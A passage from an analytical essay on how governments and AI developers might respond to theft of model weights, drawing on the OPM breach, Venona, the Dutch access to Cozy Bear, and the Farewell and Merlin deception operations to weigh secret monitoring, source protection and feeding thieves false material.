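Beth Cobert, who had taken over as acting director, responded the same day in *Report on Cyber Intrusions at OPM* (2016). She disagreed with many aspects of the findings and listed what the agency had since improved, including a second login check for everyone who used its systems. The committee's Democrats put more of the blame on contractors. Their *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) argues that the government demanded too little security from the companies it hired, and that OPM's own new tools had caught the spies when the intelligence agencies had not. Neither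 Cobert's post nor the Democrats' summary addresses the complaint about silence.

### Watching, weak security and silence

Of everything OPM lost, the manuals are what it could most plausibly blame on its decision to watch the intruder. The House Oversight Committee and ODNI both say that the intruder took them while OPM was monitoring. But Nextgov reported that OPM learned of the theft before it started logging, and Chaffetz said that the intruders already had a "roadmap" of the network when US-CERT raised the alarm. These accounts are compatible if the intruders took the documents in several batches, in which case watching them led only to the loss of the later batches.

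It is also unclear how much the manuals helped. A witness told the committee that they might contain account names and machine addresses for critical systems, but Seymour described the security documents as outdated. Even if the two groups were connected, the second may not have needed the manuals, since it had a working login and could explore for itself.

Weak security did more of the damage than the decision to watch the first intruder. If OPM had evicted that intruder on 21 March, the second could still have logged in on 7 May, because the eviction would not have changed the password stolen from a KeyPoint employee. OPM would also still have lacked the missing logs. A second login check would have made the stolen password much less useful, and the government had long required agencies to have one. OPM did not introduce one for remote logins until early 2015, and Krebs on Security quotes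 the committee's conclusion that it would have shut the intruder out.

The watch may have contributed to the theft of 21.5 million files by taking up the time of a small security team. OPM spent about $7 million a year on cybersecurity, less than most agencies. Chaffetz argued that it should have secured its data in March 2014 and then "pulled the plug". His complaint is about the order of work, since OPM could have strengthened its logins while it watched. The first intruder might have assumed that a new login check was overdue compliance with an old rule. The check might also have locked the intruder out and ended the watch, but that seems a small loss compared with the theft of the files.

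The *New York Times* story is partial evidence of whether an earlier announcement would have stopped the second intruder. It revealed to the public, and to the thieves, that officials knew someone had been looking for the files of people with security clearances. The second intruder was not frightened away, but registered a new internet domain for controlling malware on 29 July and kept copying those files into August. However, the publicity came with official assurances that no personal data had been taken, so it put little pressure on OPM to take emergency measures. The committee dates the start of the copying only to July, so it is impossible to tell whether the story made the thief hurry.

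An announcement in March, before the login of 7 May, might have prompted contractors to check their networks. Something similar happened in August 2014, when, after press reports of a break-in at another background-check company, Seymour asked KeyPoint to let government specialists test its network. The first team found no malware, but a second team found some on two computers in September. Eric Hess, KeyPoint's chief executive, told the House Oversight Committee that the malware had not worked properly and that he had seen no evidence linking it to the OPM breach. The background files had already been stolen by September, and the discovery did not lead investigators to the intruder inside OPM, who remained undetected for another seven months.

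OPM could have confidentially asked KeyPoint in March to run the same test and to confirm that its employees were the ones using their accounts. Public disclosure would have helped mainly by shaming OPM into adding the second login check before July, but the agency had ignored years of warnings from its own inspector general and might not have moved that fast. Earlier disclosure alone therefore probably would not have stopped the theft, though it would have given Congress and OPM's employees a chance to insist on better protection while the files were still safe.

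Barron-DiCamillo pointed to a drawback of publicity. Victims call in US-CERT voluntarily, and she feared that even her appearance before the committee would make companies less willing to report break-ins. If a government announced every intrusion, it might therefore learn of fewer.

### When secret watching can work

A victim who watches an intruder instead of evicting them accepts some loss in exchange for information. That loss can grow if the intruder takes things the watchers cannot see, reaches the most valuable data, or acts before the victim can evict them, or if someone else is stealing in the meantime. To watch safely, the victim therefore needs to see the whole network, keep valuable data out of the intruder's reach, decide in advance when to evict, and search for other intruders. OPM evicted the first intruder before they reached the background files, but it met none of the other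 three requirements.

Because OPM's logs are missing, investigators will probably never know what the intruders touched for about 17 months from July 2012. An AI developer is likely to keep better records, but it has more to watch. OPM's files were concentrated in a few systems, whereas a popular model runs on many servers, each of which needs the weights in its memory to answer customers. If 1,000 machines each hold a full copy and the developer can monitor 99 per cent of them, a thief could copy the whole model unseen from any of the other ten.

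The developer could settle for watching every route out of the data centres, since there are fewer routes than machines inside. This would protect the weights if the developer could recognise them when a thief hid them in ordinary replies. But it would reveal less about how the intruder moves around inside, which is much of what the watchers want to learn.

OPM could have put some data out of the intruder's reach without stopping its daily work. At the hearing, Chaffetz asked why it kept background files on its network for people it was not currently investigating, and it could have taken those files offline. It could not do this with every system. The inspector general had suggested that OPM consider shutting down 11 of its 47 main systems, whose security approvals had lapsed, and Archuleta answered that retired employees would then go unpaid and new clearances would stop.

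A developer can likewise disconnect old models that customers no longer use, and perhaps unreleased ones, although researchers would have to stop working on those. But it has to keep the model it is selling on its servers or close the service. Encryption only partly solves the problem. Archuleta said it would not have protected OPM's files, because the thieves had stolen the credentials of people who were allowed to decrypt them. Similarly, a server that runs a model normally has to decrypt the weights.

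An intruder can therefore still reach the model on sale, so the developer can watch the intruder most safely once that model has already been stolen and everything newer is offline.

The keylogger was a good signal for OPM to evict the intruder because the intruder still had to collect passwords and then use them. Even so, officials had to plan the eviction quickly once they saw the keylogger. An AI developer might have much less time. A data centre connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry a one-terabyte file in under 14 minutes, so a developer who waits for the transfer to begin will probably lose the model unless an automated system cuts the connection.

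The developer would need to choose an earlier signal. If access to the weights requires two people's approval, as at Anthropic, the developer could evict the intruder as soon as the intruder compromises either approver's account. It would also need to rehearse the eviction in advance and authorize someone to order it at any hour. Officials should agree on the signal before they start watching, because those who want one more day of intelligence will be tempted to change it.

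**Other intruders.** During the watch, US-CERT searched for signs of the intruder it already knew about. No one noticed the second intruder, even though the committee later found that the two groups used similar malware. In April 2015 OPM installed a new security tool on about 13,000 machines. The head of Cylance, which made the tool, told Dark Reading that it found more than 2,000 pieces of malware and two Chinese groups.

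A search on that scale in April 2014 might have exposed the second group's earlier traces, but the first intruder would probably have noticed new software appearing on thousands of machines. Investigators can search more quietly by going through login records without touching the machines, and by asking each contractor whether its staff were at work when their accounts were active. A developer should be able to do this for the fairly small number of people who can reach its weights. It would have to include suppliers' staff, since the people who got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026 also came through contractors. KeyPoint's case suggests that even then the developer could not be sure nobody else was inside, since KeyPoint got a clean result in August but infected computers turned up there in September. Each further search would also give the known intruder another chance to notice.

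## Protecting the source that revealed the theft

The intruder whom OPM evicted in May 2014 could tell that someone had noticed the break-in, but not how. A state that has evicted a thief no longer needs to hide that it detected the theft, but it may still want to hide the source that revealed it. A spy inside the thief's organisation can keep reporting for years, so a government might stay silent to protect that spy long after the stolen model has gone out of date.

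### How a thief works back to the source

A thief who learns that a government knows about the theft can ask who could have revealed it. In an invented example, a government announces on 1 June that a foreign agency has stolen a company's weights and is running the model in a particular city. Two hundred people at the agency know about the theft, and 30 of them know which city. If the agency moved the model there on 20 May, it can rule out anyone who heard about the move after the announcement, which leaves perhaps 12 people. It can then search their phones and travel records, keep the next secret from them, or tell each of them a slightly different version of it and see which one reaches the other government.

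If the government learned of the theft from an intercepted message, the agency behind the theft can list the phones, accounts and cables that carried the information. It can replace them all without finding out which one was intercepted. The government would then lose whatever else it had been learning from them.

American investigators hunted Soviet spies in much the same way in the 1940s, using decoded Soviet telegrams. A January 1945 telegram mentioned that an agent with the cover name SIMA had moved to the Justice Department's headquarters in Washington. According to Benson and Warner's *Venona* (1996), a documentary history issued by the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI identified her in December 1948 as Judith Coplon, a young analyst. Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with the codebreakers, said the date of her transfer from New York settled the identification.

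Other searches took longer. In February 1949 the codebreakers noticed that some Soviet messages quoted telegrams sent to the British embassy in Washington during the war. They needed another two years to work out that three cover names belonged to one agent. By May 1951 the only remaining suspect was Donald Maclean, a British diplomat, who soon fled to the Soviet Union.

The method can also pick out the wrong person. The FBI looked for an agent called ANTENNA, whom one telegram seemed to describe as a 25-year-old Communist in New York who had taken a course at Cooper Union and worked for the Army at Fort Monmouth. Another telegram gave his wife's name as Ethel. Investigators found a man who matched, Joseph Weichbrod, whose wife was also called Ethel. ANTENNA was Julius Rosenberg, according to a 1956 memo by Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, which The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the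 Cold* quotes at length. When codebreakers recovered more of the first telegram, they found that it was a request to recruit somebody else. A thief's security officers could make a similar mistake and leave the real source in place, but no government could count on that.

A state can expose a source without announcing anything, by acting on what the source reported. In the late 1950s Petr Popov, an officer in Soviet military intelligence (the GRU), was spying for the CIA in East Germany. With his help the CIA spotted one of a pair of GRU officers living under false identities, and the FBI followed the pair around New York in 1957. The pair almost certainly noticed the surveillance, and they disappeared early the next year. Benson and Warner list their flight and their report to Moscow among the factors that soon led to Popov's arrest. A developer that suddenly moves its weights to a new data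 centre because of a spy's warning could expose the spy in a similar way.

### What each kind of discovery would give away

A developer that catches a theft through its own logs can usually say so without revealing much. The thief already knew that the developer kept logs, and mainly learns that the developer checked them. A detailed account could help the next thief avoid detection, but the developer can leave out the details, and it can build a new detection method if the old one stops working. A government may still want to wait until the developer has evicted the intruder, for the same reasons it would avoid tipping off any intruder.

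When the thief offers the stolen model to the public, a state reveals even less about its sources by saying it recognised the model from its answers, since anyone could have run the test. The thief might respond by withdrawing the model. Investigators would then lose a convenient way to study it, though they would keep the answers they had already collected.

An engineer who reports a suspicious colleague or an approach by foreign intelligence officers is easier to identify. If those officers approached only three employees, they will have only three people to suspect when they hear that the theft was detected. However, the engineer probably lives in the victim's country, where the police can offer protection, and may have nothing more to report. The government would lose much more if the engineer had pretended to accept the approach and was still meeting the officers.

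A spy or an intercept inside the thief's organisation is the hardest kind of source to replace. The thief can arrest the spy, and recruiting another in the same office may take years or be impossible. The government would also lose its best chance of hearing about the next theft or learning whether the thief had passed the model to anyone else.

Officials can sometimes use a secret source's tip to find other evidence that they can disclose without exposing the source. If a spy reports that a company's weights have been stolen, the company can search its old logs for the transfer, and the government can then cite the logs. This works only if the logs contain a trace and the thief believes the company could have found it without a tip. A thief who copied a backup that nobody was monitoring would know that the company had not discovered the theft on its own, and would start looking for the spy.

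### Naming the thief after OPM and Sony

The United States faced this choice in the summer of 2015. Officials had little private doubt that China was behind the OPM thefts, but they had to decide whether to say so publicly. According to *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, a *Washington Post* story carried by the Australian broadcaster SBS, the Obama administration chose not to accuse China publicly, partly because it didn't want to reveal its evidence. Investigators had traced the intrusion and had probably also used intercepted communications of foreign officials. One official told the newspaper that the government did not "see enough benefit" in an accusation to outweigh the possible loss of intelligence.

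China could already guess that it was under suspicion. James Clapper, the head of US intelligence, had called it the leading suspect, and the security firm CrowdStrike had linked the hackers to the Chinese government using technical evidence that officials provided. But James Lewis, a computer security expert who had spoken to senior officials, told The Daily Beast that an official accusation would lead to demands for proof, and that meeting those demands could show Chinese hackers how American agencies tracked them (*Team Obama Knows China Is Behind the OPM Hack*, 2015).

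Officials had other reasons. The Daily Beast reported that the White House did not want a quarrel during the final talks on Iran's nuclear programme, which included China, or before President Xi Jinping's visit that September. Many officials also regarded OPM as a fair target for spies, and Clapper said the United States would have done the same if it could. Another official worried that China might respond to criminal charges by indicting NSA staff. Some officials feared that a public row would lead foreign spies to tighten their security, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. That would have made American spying harder even if nobody had revealed a source.

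These were all reasons to stay silent, so it is impossible to tell how much protecting sources contributed. Officials may also find source protection the most convenient reason to give, since outsiders can't check it.

Critics thought that silence would invite more theft. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, told the *Post* that governments had deterred spies during the Cold War by arresting or expelling them, whereas a hacker working from China or Russia faces no personal risk. Senator Susan Collins saw "a lot of deterrence value" in showing that the government knew who was responsible. The administration considered imposing sanctions without publicly mentioning OPM, while telling China privately that the theft was part of the reason. Other governments considering a similar theft would not know that this one had contributed to the sanctions.

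President Obama had responded quite differently a few months earlier, after hackers attacked Sony Pictures in late 2014, apparently to stop it releasing a comedy about North Korea's leader. He quickly blamed North Korea and increased sanctions. Officials told the *Post* that the destructive and coercive nature of the attack justified the stronger response. *The Bullshit Excuses for Not Retaliating for OPM* (2015), a post on the American national security blog emptywheel, argued that the Sony case disproved the official explanation, because the government had given the public no more proof against North Korea than against China and had simply asked to be trusted. The post suggested that the United States avoids retaliating against countries strong enough to hit back, and that China's leverage over the people in the stolen files made officials more cautious.

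The Sony case shows that a government can accuse another state while withholding most of its evidence. But an accusation without evidence is less persuasive, especially to allies the government wants to join in sanctions, and the accused state may start looking for a leak anyway. Naming the culprit reveals little about the accuser's sources if private firms have already reached the same conclusion from the malware, but a great deal if the thief left no technical trace.

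A theft of weights from a company would only partly resemble either case. The thief might be an intelligence service, as at OPM, but the victim would be a business. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking companies including US Steel and Westinghouse, because it considered commercial theft outside the accepted limits of spying. Officials could therefore find it harder to accept a weight theft as ordinary spying, and if they stayed silent, protecting sources would have to be a larger part of the reason. In emptywheel's view, prosecutors probably chose the steel case partly because they could separate its evidence from more sensitive matters. If so, governments may be most willing to accuse publicly when the proof would reveal little that is sensitive.

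### The Dutch view of Cozy Bear

In the summer of 2014, the Dutch intelligence service AIVD gained a source that most governments would go to great lengths to protect. Its hackers got into a computer network in a university building near Red Square in Moscow. According to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections* (January 2018), the network belonged to Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group. The Dutch could follow the group's attacks as they happened. They also took over a security camera in the corridor, photographed everyone who entered the room, and compared the faces with those of known Russian spies. From this they concluded that the group belonged to the SVR, the service that later broke into SolarWinds.

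That November the Dutch saw the group preparing to attack the US State Department and warned the Americans. For 24 hours the Russians tried one control server after another. The Dutch had told American defenders where the servers were, and the defenders cut each connection. They used the source heavily without giving it away. The Russians must have noticed that somebody was blocking them, but the State Department's own staff could have seen the connections too, so the Russians had an explanation that did not involve a spy in Moscow.

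The source became public in stages. American officials told reporters that a "western ally" had helped, and in March 2017 the NSA's deputy director publicly described how defenders had been able to see the attackers change their methods. Reports mentioned the camera footage before anyone named the country, according to The Independent. By then the SVR could have checked its cameras and drawn up a fairly short list of Western services capable of such an operation. De Volkskrant and the television programme *Nieuwsuur* then named the Dutch. The AIVD declined to comment, and the Dutch interior minister would say only that she was happy with her country's security services, according to Courthouse News.

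The AIVD's access lasted between one and two and a half years. Even a new firewall can end such access, and the AIVD had lost its own by the time of the 2018 reports, so the publicity probably deprived the Dutch of little current intelligence from that network. But it helped the SVR understand what had happened, and it damaged trust. De Volkskrant's sources described anger in the Dutch services, which became more cautious about what they shared.

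A government that learns of a weight theft from an ally's source therefore also has to consider the ally's interests. It may gain from an announcement while the ally loses the source, and the ally may then withhold its next warning. Leaders' own staff may also disagree with a decision to protect a source. The American leaks came from officials who wanted to prove that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election, which the president-elect would not acknowledge.

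### Venona

The longest public record of a government protecting such a source concerns another technology theft that could not be undone. During the Second World War, Soviet agents copied secrets of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. American codebreakers discovered many of these agents through a project later named Venona, which the government kept from the public for decades after Moscow had learned of it.

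Soviet missions in the United States sent coded messages home over commercial telegraph lines, and the US Army kept copies. To prepare a message, a clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook and replaced it with a number. The clerk then added random digits from a page of a one-time pad, a booklet that only the sender and receiver were supposed to have. If nobody uses a page twice, an eavesdropper cannot recover the message. But in early 1942 the Soviet centre that made the pads printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into different booklets. When two messages used the same page, the codebreakers could subtract one from the other, which cancelled out the random digits and left the difference between the two coded texts. Analysts could slowly reconstruct the codebook from these differences.

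Gene Grabeel, a former schoolteacher, began the project on 1 February 1943 at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia. The work was slow. The codebreakers could eventually read 49 per cent of the messages that the KGB, the main Soviet spy agency, sent from New York in 1944, but under 2 per cent of those from 1942, according to the NSA's *Venona Story*. On 20 December 1946 Meredith Gardner, the chief translator, read a two-year-old message that listed leading Manhattan Project scientists.

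In September 1949 the FBI concluded that an agent with the cover names REST and CHARLES was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, because one of the telegrams quoted a paper he had written. British officials questioned him, and he confessed in January 1950. A British court convicted him on his confession, which prosecutors could present without mentioning the telegrams. Fuchs also gave information that led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold. Gold's information helped the FBI find David Greenglass, a soldier at the Los Alamos laboratory, who also confessed and named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

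The FBI took a similar approach with Coplon. It sent bait documents through her office, and in March 1949 arrested her while she was with a Soviet official and had papers in her purse. At her trial, Lamphere said only that a reliable "confidential informant" had raised suspicion, and the jury did not learn that the informant was a set of telegrams.

Theodore Hall, who was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos in 1944, gave the FBI nothing comparable. The codebreakers read a message from that year about his recruitment, and agents questioned him in 1951, but the government never charged him. Benson and Warner think this was probably because prosecutors could not have made a case without revealing the codebreaking.

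Belmont's memo suggests that the telegrams might not have convicted Hall anyway. Belmont wanted to keep Moscow from learning how much the Americans had read, but he worried more that the telegrams would fail as evidence. A judge might exclude them as hearsay. Even if a jury saw them, they were fragments full of gaps and cover names, and their translations might later change. Secrecy was therefore only one obstacle to putting atomic spies on trial. Historians and voters don't apply the rules of evidence, so Belmont's legal doubts do not explain why the government also kept the findings from them.

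Probably in the spring of 1944, a White House aide told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. On 1 May the KGB changed how its messages indicated which part of the pad to use, and the new method made the codebreakers' work easier. A warning this vague may not help a target find its real weakness.

William Weisband gave Moscow better information. He was a Soviet agent who joined Arlington Hall's Russian section in 1945 and advised the codebreakers on the language. Gardner remembered him watching as the list of atomic scientists emerged. Benson and Warner think he could have reported by 1947 that the Americans were reading KGB messages, but *Secrecy*, a 1997 official history of American secrecy, dates his warning to the summer of 1948. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who also worked for Moscow, arrived in Washington in the autumn of 1949 and regularly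 received translations.

By late September 1949 Philby knew that investigators suspected Fuchs. The next month Moscow began telling its American agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to escape through Mexico, and at least two couriers, Morris and Lona Cohen, got away. Weisband lost his job in 1950 after another Soviet agent named him. The government never charged him with spying, but he served a year in prison for failing to appear before a grand jury.

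Moscow could warn its agents and change its codes, but publicity could not have stopped the codebreakers from working on the messages they already had. By 1948 Moscow had sent nearly all the messages that used duplicate pages, and the Army had copies. Venona is therefore a poor guide to the danger of exposing a spy or a phone tap, which the thief can cut off at once.

### The case against the Venona secret, and for it

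The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), which Congress created and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired, used Venona as a leading example of harmful secrecy. By 1950 at least some officials knew that Moscow had learned of the project. *Secrecy*, the historical appendix to the commission's report, says, "It was the American public that did not know." Lamphere described the project in a book in 1986, and the NSA did not release the first translations until July 1995.

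Meanwhile, Americans argued about Soviet spying without the best evidence. Some believed the government was protecting traitors, and others that it was persecuting innocent people such as the Rosenbergs. Benson and Warner agree that secrecy had "a political and social price". Senator Joseph McCarthy exploited the confusion by accusing federal workers of disloyalty on flimsy grounds. Moynihan, in *Chairman's Foreword*, argued the government could have calmed the country by being more open. He imagined it telling the public in early 1949 that the Soviet Union had obtained many American plans and would soon have its own bomb, but that Soviet scientists could have built one without those plans.

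The government could probably have said this without mentioning the telegrams. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet code clerk, defected in Canada in 1945 and revealed that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and a Canadian government report confirmed the wider spying in 1946. Officials who wanted to warn the public could have cited Gouzenko, because Moscow already knew he had defected. But they could not have used him to prove particular Americans guilty, and much of the public quarrel was about individuals.

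Secrecy may also have kept the findings from the president, though Philby began reading the translations in Washington in the autumn of 1949. That October, an admiral proposed telling Harry Truman and the head of the CIA about the telegrams, but Carter Clarke, an Army general closely involved in the project, objected. Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with Clarke and said he would inform the president himself if the contents required it.

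Historians still disagree about what Truman heard. According to Warner's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 2000), the FBI sent one of Truman's advisers a "carefully paraphrased" report in October 1950 that Harry Dexter White, a former Treasury official, had been a Soviet spy. Warner doubts that it reached Truman, who had dismissed earlier charges against White as a "red herring". Even if it did, Truman might not have believed a claim with no visible source. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, had already discredited himself in 1946 with a list of supposed spies that mixed sound names with absurd ones, including Dean Acheson, then the second most senior official at the State Department. If a government hides the source of a warning about stolen weights, its own leaders might not believe the warning either.

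Benson and Warner judge that the secrecy was "not illogical" at the time. The United States was fighting in Korea and might soon have been at war with the Soviet Union. Its military leaders almost certainly thought any advantage in codebreaking too valuable to give up, even one that Moscow knew about.

This defence is stronger than it first appears, because Moscow could know that the project existed without knowing everything it had found. Philby left Washington in 1951, and two years later American analysts broke an older KGB code, which let them read more messages from 1942 and 1943. Some of the agents in those messages might still have been active. The CIA also used the translations to check the stories of Soviet defectors. If it had published them, Moscow could have prepared a false defector whose account matched.

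The argument for secrecy weakened as the messages aged. Investigators were still following leads in the 1970s, but the NSA closed the project in 1980 because the material was old and analysts had exhausted the most important messages. It released nothing for another 15 years. According to NSA's *Response to DCI on VENONA*, the agency was still waiting in May 1995 for consent from GCHQ, its British counterpart, and still intended to withhold the original intercepts to protect sources and methods. The Soviet Union had dissolved more than three years earlier. Habit and the need for an ally's agreement might explain such a long delay, but the Korean War cannot.

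### When the source is worth the silence

How much a government should give up to protect a source depends mainly on what the source could still reveal. A spy who works where the thief runs the stolen model might report plans to use it, copies given to other states, and preparations for the next theft. Suppose disclosing the theft would raise the chance that the thief finds the spy within a year from 5 per cent to 30 per cent. The government would be accepting an extra 25-point risk of losing the spy's future reports, and the spy would face the same added risk of prison or death. If the spy has already left the country, the government risks much less, though the thief might still punish the spy's relatives or learn how the government recruits.

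A second source reduces the loss only if it would still be usable after the disclosure. A government might lose two spies in the same office to one investigation, but it probably wouldn't lose both a spy and a set of company logs that way. If the logs prove the theft, the government can announce it without revealing that it has a spy. If only the spy can identify the thief, the announcement can leave out the name.

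Silence also protects less once the thief has found the source. A government may be slow to realise that this has happened, as the Americans were with Weisband, and may go on accepting the drawbacks of secrecy to protect a source its rival already knows about. When it does find out, it still has to work out how much the thief knows, because a full account of the theft could reveal a second spy or show which documents the first one copied.

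All of this can change while the government keeps quiet. A spy may retire or defect, the thief may replace its phones, or a private firm may work out who was responsible and publish its findings. A government that withholds news of a theft to protect a source therefore needs to set a date to review the decision, and to include someone in the review who doesn't run the source, since those who do will usually want to keep the theft secret.

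## Feeding the thief false material

In 1949 the FBI sent bait documents through Judith Coplon's office to catch her taking them. A state can also feed a thief false material in the hope that the thief will believe it and waste time and money on it. This takes more secrecy than protecting a spy, when the government only has to hide how it learned of the theft. To deceive the thief, it usually has to hide that it knows about the theft at all, because a thief who learns of the discovery will doubt whatever they take next.

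### What a deception needs

False material has to reach the thief through a channel they trust, such as a recruited employee or a server they think they broke into unnoticed. Evicting the thief closes that channel, so a state may have to leave an intruder inside the network for weeks or months to deceive them. This carries the same risks that OPM took when it watched its intruder in secret.

The material also has to be plausible. The thief will compare it with what they already have, so most of it has to be true, and the true parts may help them.

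The state then has to find out whether the deception is working. It can tell from a server log that the thief copied a false file, but not that they believed it. It needs a source inside the thief's organisation to learn that, or has to wait until the thief does something that makes sense only if they relied on the file.

The deceiver also has to limit the harm, because false material can help the thief more than expected and can hurt people who had nothing to do with the theft. Two American operations, against the Soviet Union in the 1980s and against Iran around 2000, met some of these conditions much better than others.

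### The Farewell operation

In 1970 the Soviet leadership set up Directorate T, a KGB unit that collected Western science and technology. Its officers abroad, known as Line X, often travelled with official delegations. *The Farewell Dossier*, by Gus Weiss, describes a Soviet visitor to Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Weiss was on President Reagan's National Security Council staff and proposed feeding the Soviets false material, so he had reason to present the deception favourably.

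Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel, evaluated the material Line X collected. He volunteered to spy for France, which code-named him Farewell, and he supplied 4,000 KGB documents. President Mitterrand told Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers, showed that Line X had already obtained two thirds to three quarters of what Moscow wanted, and listed what it was still looking for.

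In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the agency supply the missing items, altered so that they "would appear genuine but would later fail". The CIA, the FBI and the Defense Department then worked with American companies to put altered products where Line X would find them. According to Weiss, the Soviets built faulty chips into military equipment and installed faulty turbines on a gas pipeline, and bad plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

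American officials had once handled a similar opportunity differently. According to Weiss, when they discovered that Line X was buying a banned computer through a front company, they replaced the machine in its shipping container with sandbags and a note. This kept the computer out of Soviet hands, but once the buyers opened the container, they knew that someone had caught them. In the later operation, the KGB had chosen the goods and the suppliers itself, so it had less reason to suspect them.

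Weiss thought the plan would succeed even if a double agent revealed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected, including the genuine material. If he was right, a deception can still work after the target learns of it. But the Soviets could instead have tested the goods that mattered most and kept using the rest.

Weiss wrote that the operation "was never detected", but it is hard to see how he could be sure. Around the time Weiss met Casey, Vetrov killed a fellow KGB officer. The investigation exposed Vetrov's spying, and the Soviet Union executed him in 1983. The CIA therefore lost its best source on Directorate T just as the deception was starting, and the KGB had good reason to think that the West knew which technology it was seeking.

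Casey also sent his deputy to warn NATO governments about Line X. Those governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Line X's work in Europe collapsed. This may have hurt Soviet collection more than the faulty goods did, but it also removed people who might have collected more of those goods. A state that intends both to deceive a thief's agents and to expel them has to deceive them first.

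The best-known story about Farewell is probably the least reliable. Thomas Reed, another former member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had planted faulty software on a Soviet gas pipeline. The Moscow Times' *Farewell Dossier Wrong in a Big Way* quotes his claim that the software caused "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". Weiss mentions the pipeline turbines but no explosion, though it would have been the most dramatic result of his idea. The timing is also tight. If the explosion happened in 1982, as Reed's account implies, the CIA had less than a year after Weiss's proposal to prepare the software and get it to the Soviets, who then had to install it.

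Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB's office in the Siberian region of Tyumen in 1982, confirmed that a pipeline exploded there but blamed poor construction, according to The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He had reason to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), a post on a blog about declassified documents, found no American government records of the explosion and relied mostly on Reed's memory. The story is therefore weak evidence of what planted technology can do.

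### Operation Merlin

In the late 1990s the CIA tried to mislead Iran's nuclear programme with a flawed blueprint. The plan is unusually well documented because the United States later prosecuted Jeffrey Sterling, a CIA officer who had managed it, for leaking it to a reporter. The exhibits from his trial, collected in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jeffrey Alexander Sterling* (2015), include dozens of pages of declassified CIA cables.

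The blueprint was for a firing set, the device that sets off a nuclear weapon's detonators. The CIA wanted Iran to spend years trying to build one that could not work. To deliver the plans, it used a former Soviet weapons engineer, code-named Merlin, who had moved to the United States. He was to pose as a middleman selling secrets, and he wrote to Iranian scientists and institutions for well over a year to make himself known. CIA officers told him the main aim was to gather information, and tried to keep him from suspecting that the plans were flawed.

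Scientists at an American national laboratory built a working copy of a Russian firing set with the help of another former Soviet expert. They then hid many flaws in the design, expecting that fixing one might cause others. If Iran found a mistake, it might blame the supposed designer's poor memory. They also left out the details of two components that this designer would not have known how to make.

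In *Leak Trial of CIA Whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling*, a critical report on the testimony, Wheeler found the disguise less convincing. The parts list was in English, although the plans were supposed to come from a Russian laboratory. The details missing from the plans were also ones the other Soviet expert did not know. If Iran had shown the plans to Russian officials, those omissions might have helped them identify him, so the deception put one of the CIA's sources at risk.

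The laboratory then gave the plans to a second team of specialists, without mentioning the flaws, and asked them to make the device work. The specialists, who had more than 200 years of combined experience, took the flaws for honest mistakes. But after three months they had repaired enough of them to get a version running on a laboratory bench. Wheeler says this took five months and that the team found only a quarter of the flaws.

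In a May 1998 cable, the CIA treated this result as acceptable. The team had not tried to fit the device into a weapon, where the remaining flaws would cause more trouble, and success on the bench might give Iran false confidence. The CIA needed a clear statement that the plans could not help Iran before it could get approval to use them, and the laboratory agreed to draft a memo.

The specialists probably worked faster than Iran's engineers could have. But a recipient can learn from a design that never works, because most of it has to be accurate to be believable. James Risen, the reporter who revealed the operation in his 2006 book *State of War*, feared it had helped Iran towards a bomb. The CIA accepted that risk, but there is no public evidence that Iran built anything from the plans.

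Risen also wrote that Merlin spotted a flaw within minutes of seeing the plans and warned the Iranians about it in a letter. The cables describe a smaller problem. Merlin noticed that the drawings lacked some items on the parts list, and the officers told him the gap was deliberate. The letter Risen prints offers to answer the Iranians' questions for money and doesn't mention a mistake. It closely matches a draft Merlin showed the CIA in January 2000. Even so, a courier who believes the material is genuine may try to improve it for the buyer.

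In March 2000 Merlin took the plans to Iran's office at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes. He had trouble finding the building, and the office was empty both times he visited, so he left the package in its mailbox. Two months later a cable titled "Iranians take the initial bait" reported that Iran had sent the plans home by courier. The CIA did not tell Merlin. Knowing might have made him behave less naturally if Iran contacted him.

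The CIA learned from this that the plans had reached Iran, but not whether anyone there believed them. In March 2003 the agency was planning another approach to Iranians, which Wheeler takes as a sign that Iran had not taken the bait. Both accounts could be right if Iranian officials sent the package home and engineers there ignored it.

The CIA also needed others to stay silent. Risen told the agency in April 2003 that he was preparing a newspaper story. According to the appeals court's opinions in *US v. Jeffrey Sterling* (Diaz and Traxler, 2017), senior officials then met with *The New York Times*, which decided not to run the story. Wheeler reports that the CIA had meanwhile used Merlin to approach other countries, so a story about Iran could have warned them as well.

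### What a state could falsify after a weight theft

Deception cannot degrade a genuine copy of a model that the thief already has. The CIA could alter chips and blueprints because the Soviets and Iranians had not yet received them. After a weight theft, a state can falsify only what the thief takes next, or try to change what the thief believes about the stolen copy. If the state knows that the thief has gone and will not return, it has little reason to keep the theft secret for the sake of deception.

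A thief can also check a model far more easily than a nuclear blueprint. Iran would have had to build a firing set to find out whether the design worked, but a model thief can run the model the same afternoon and test it with any question.

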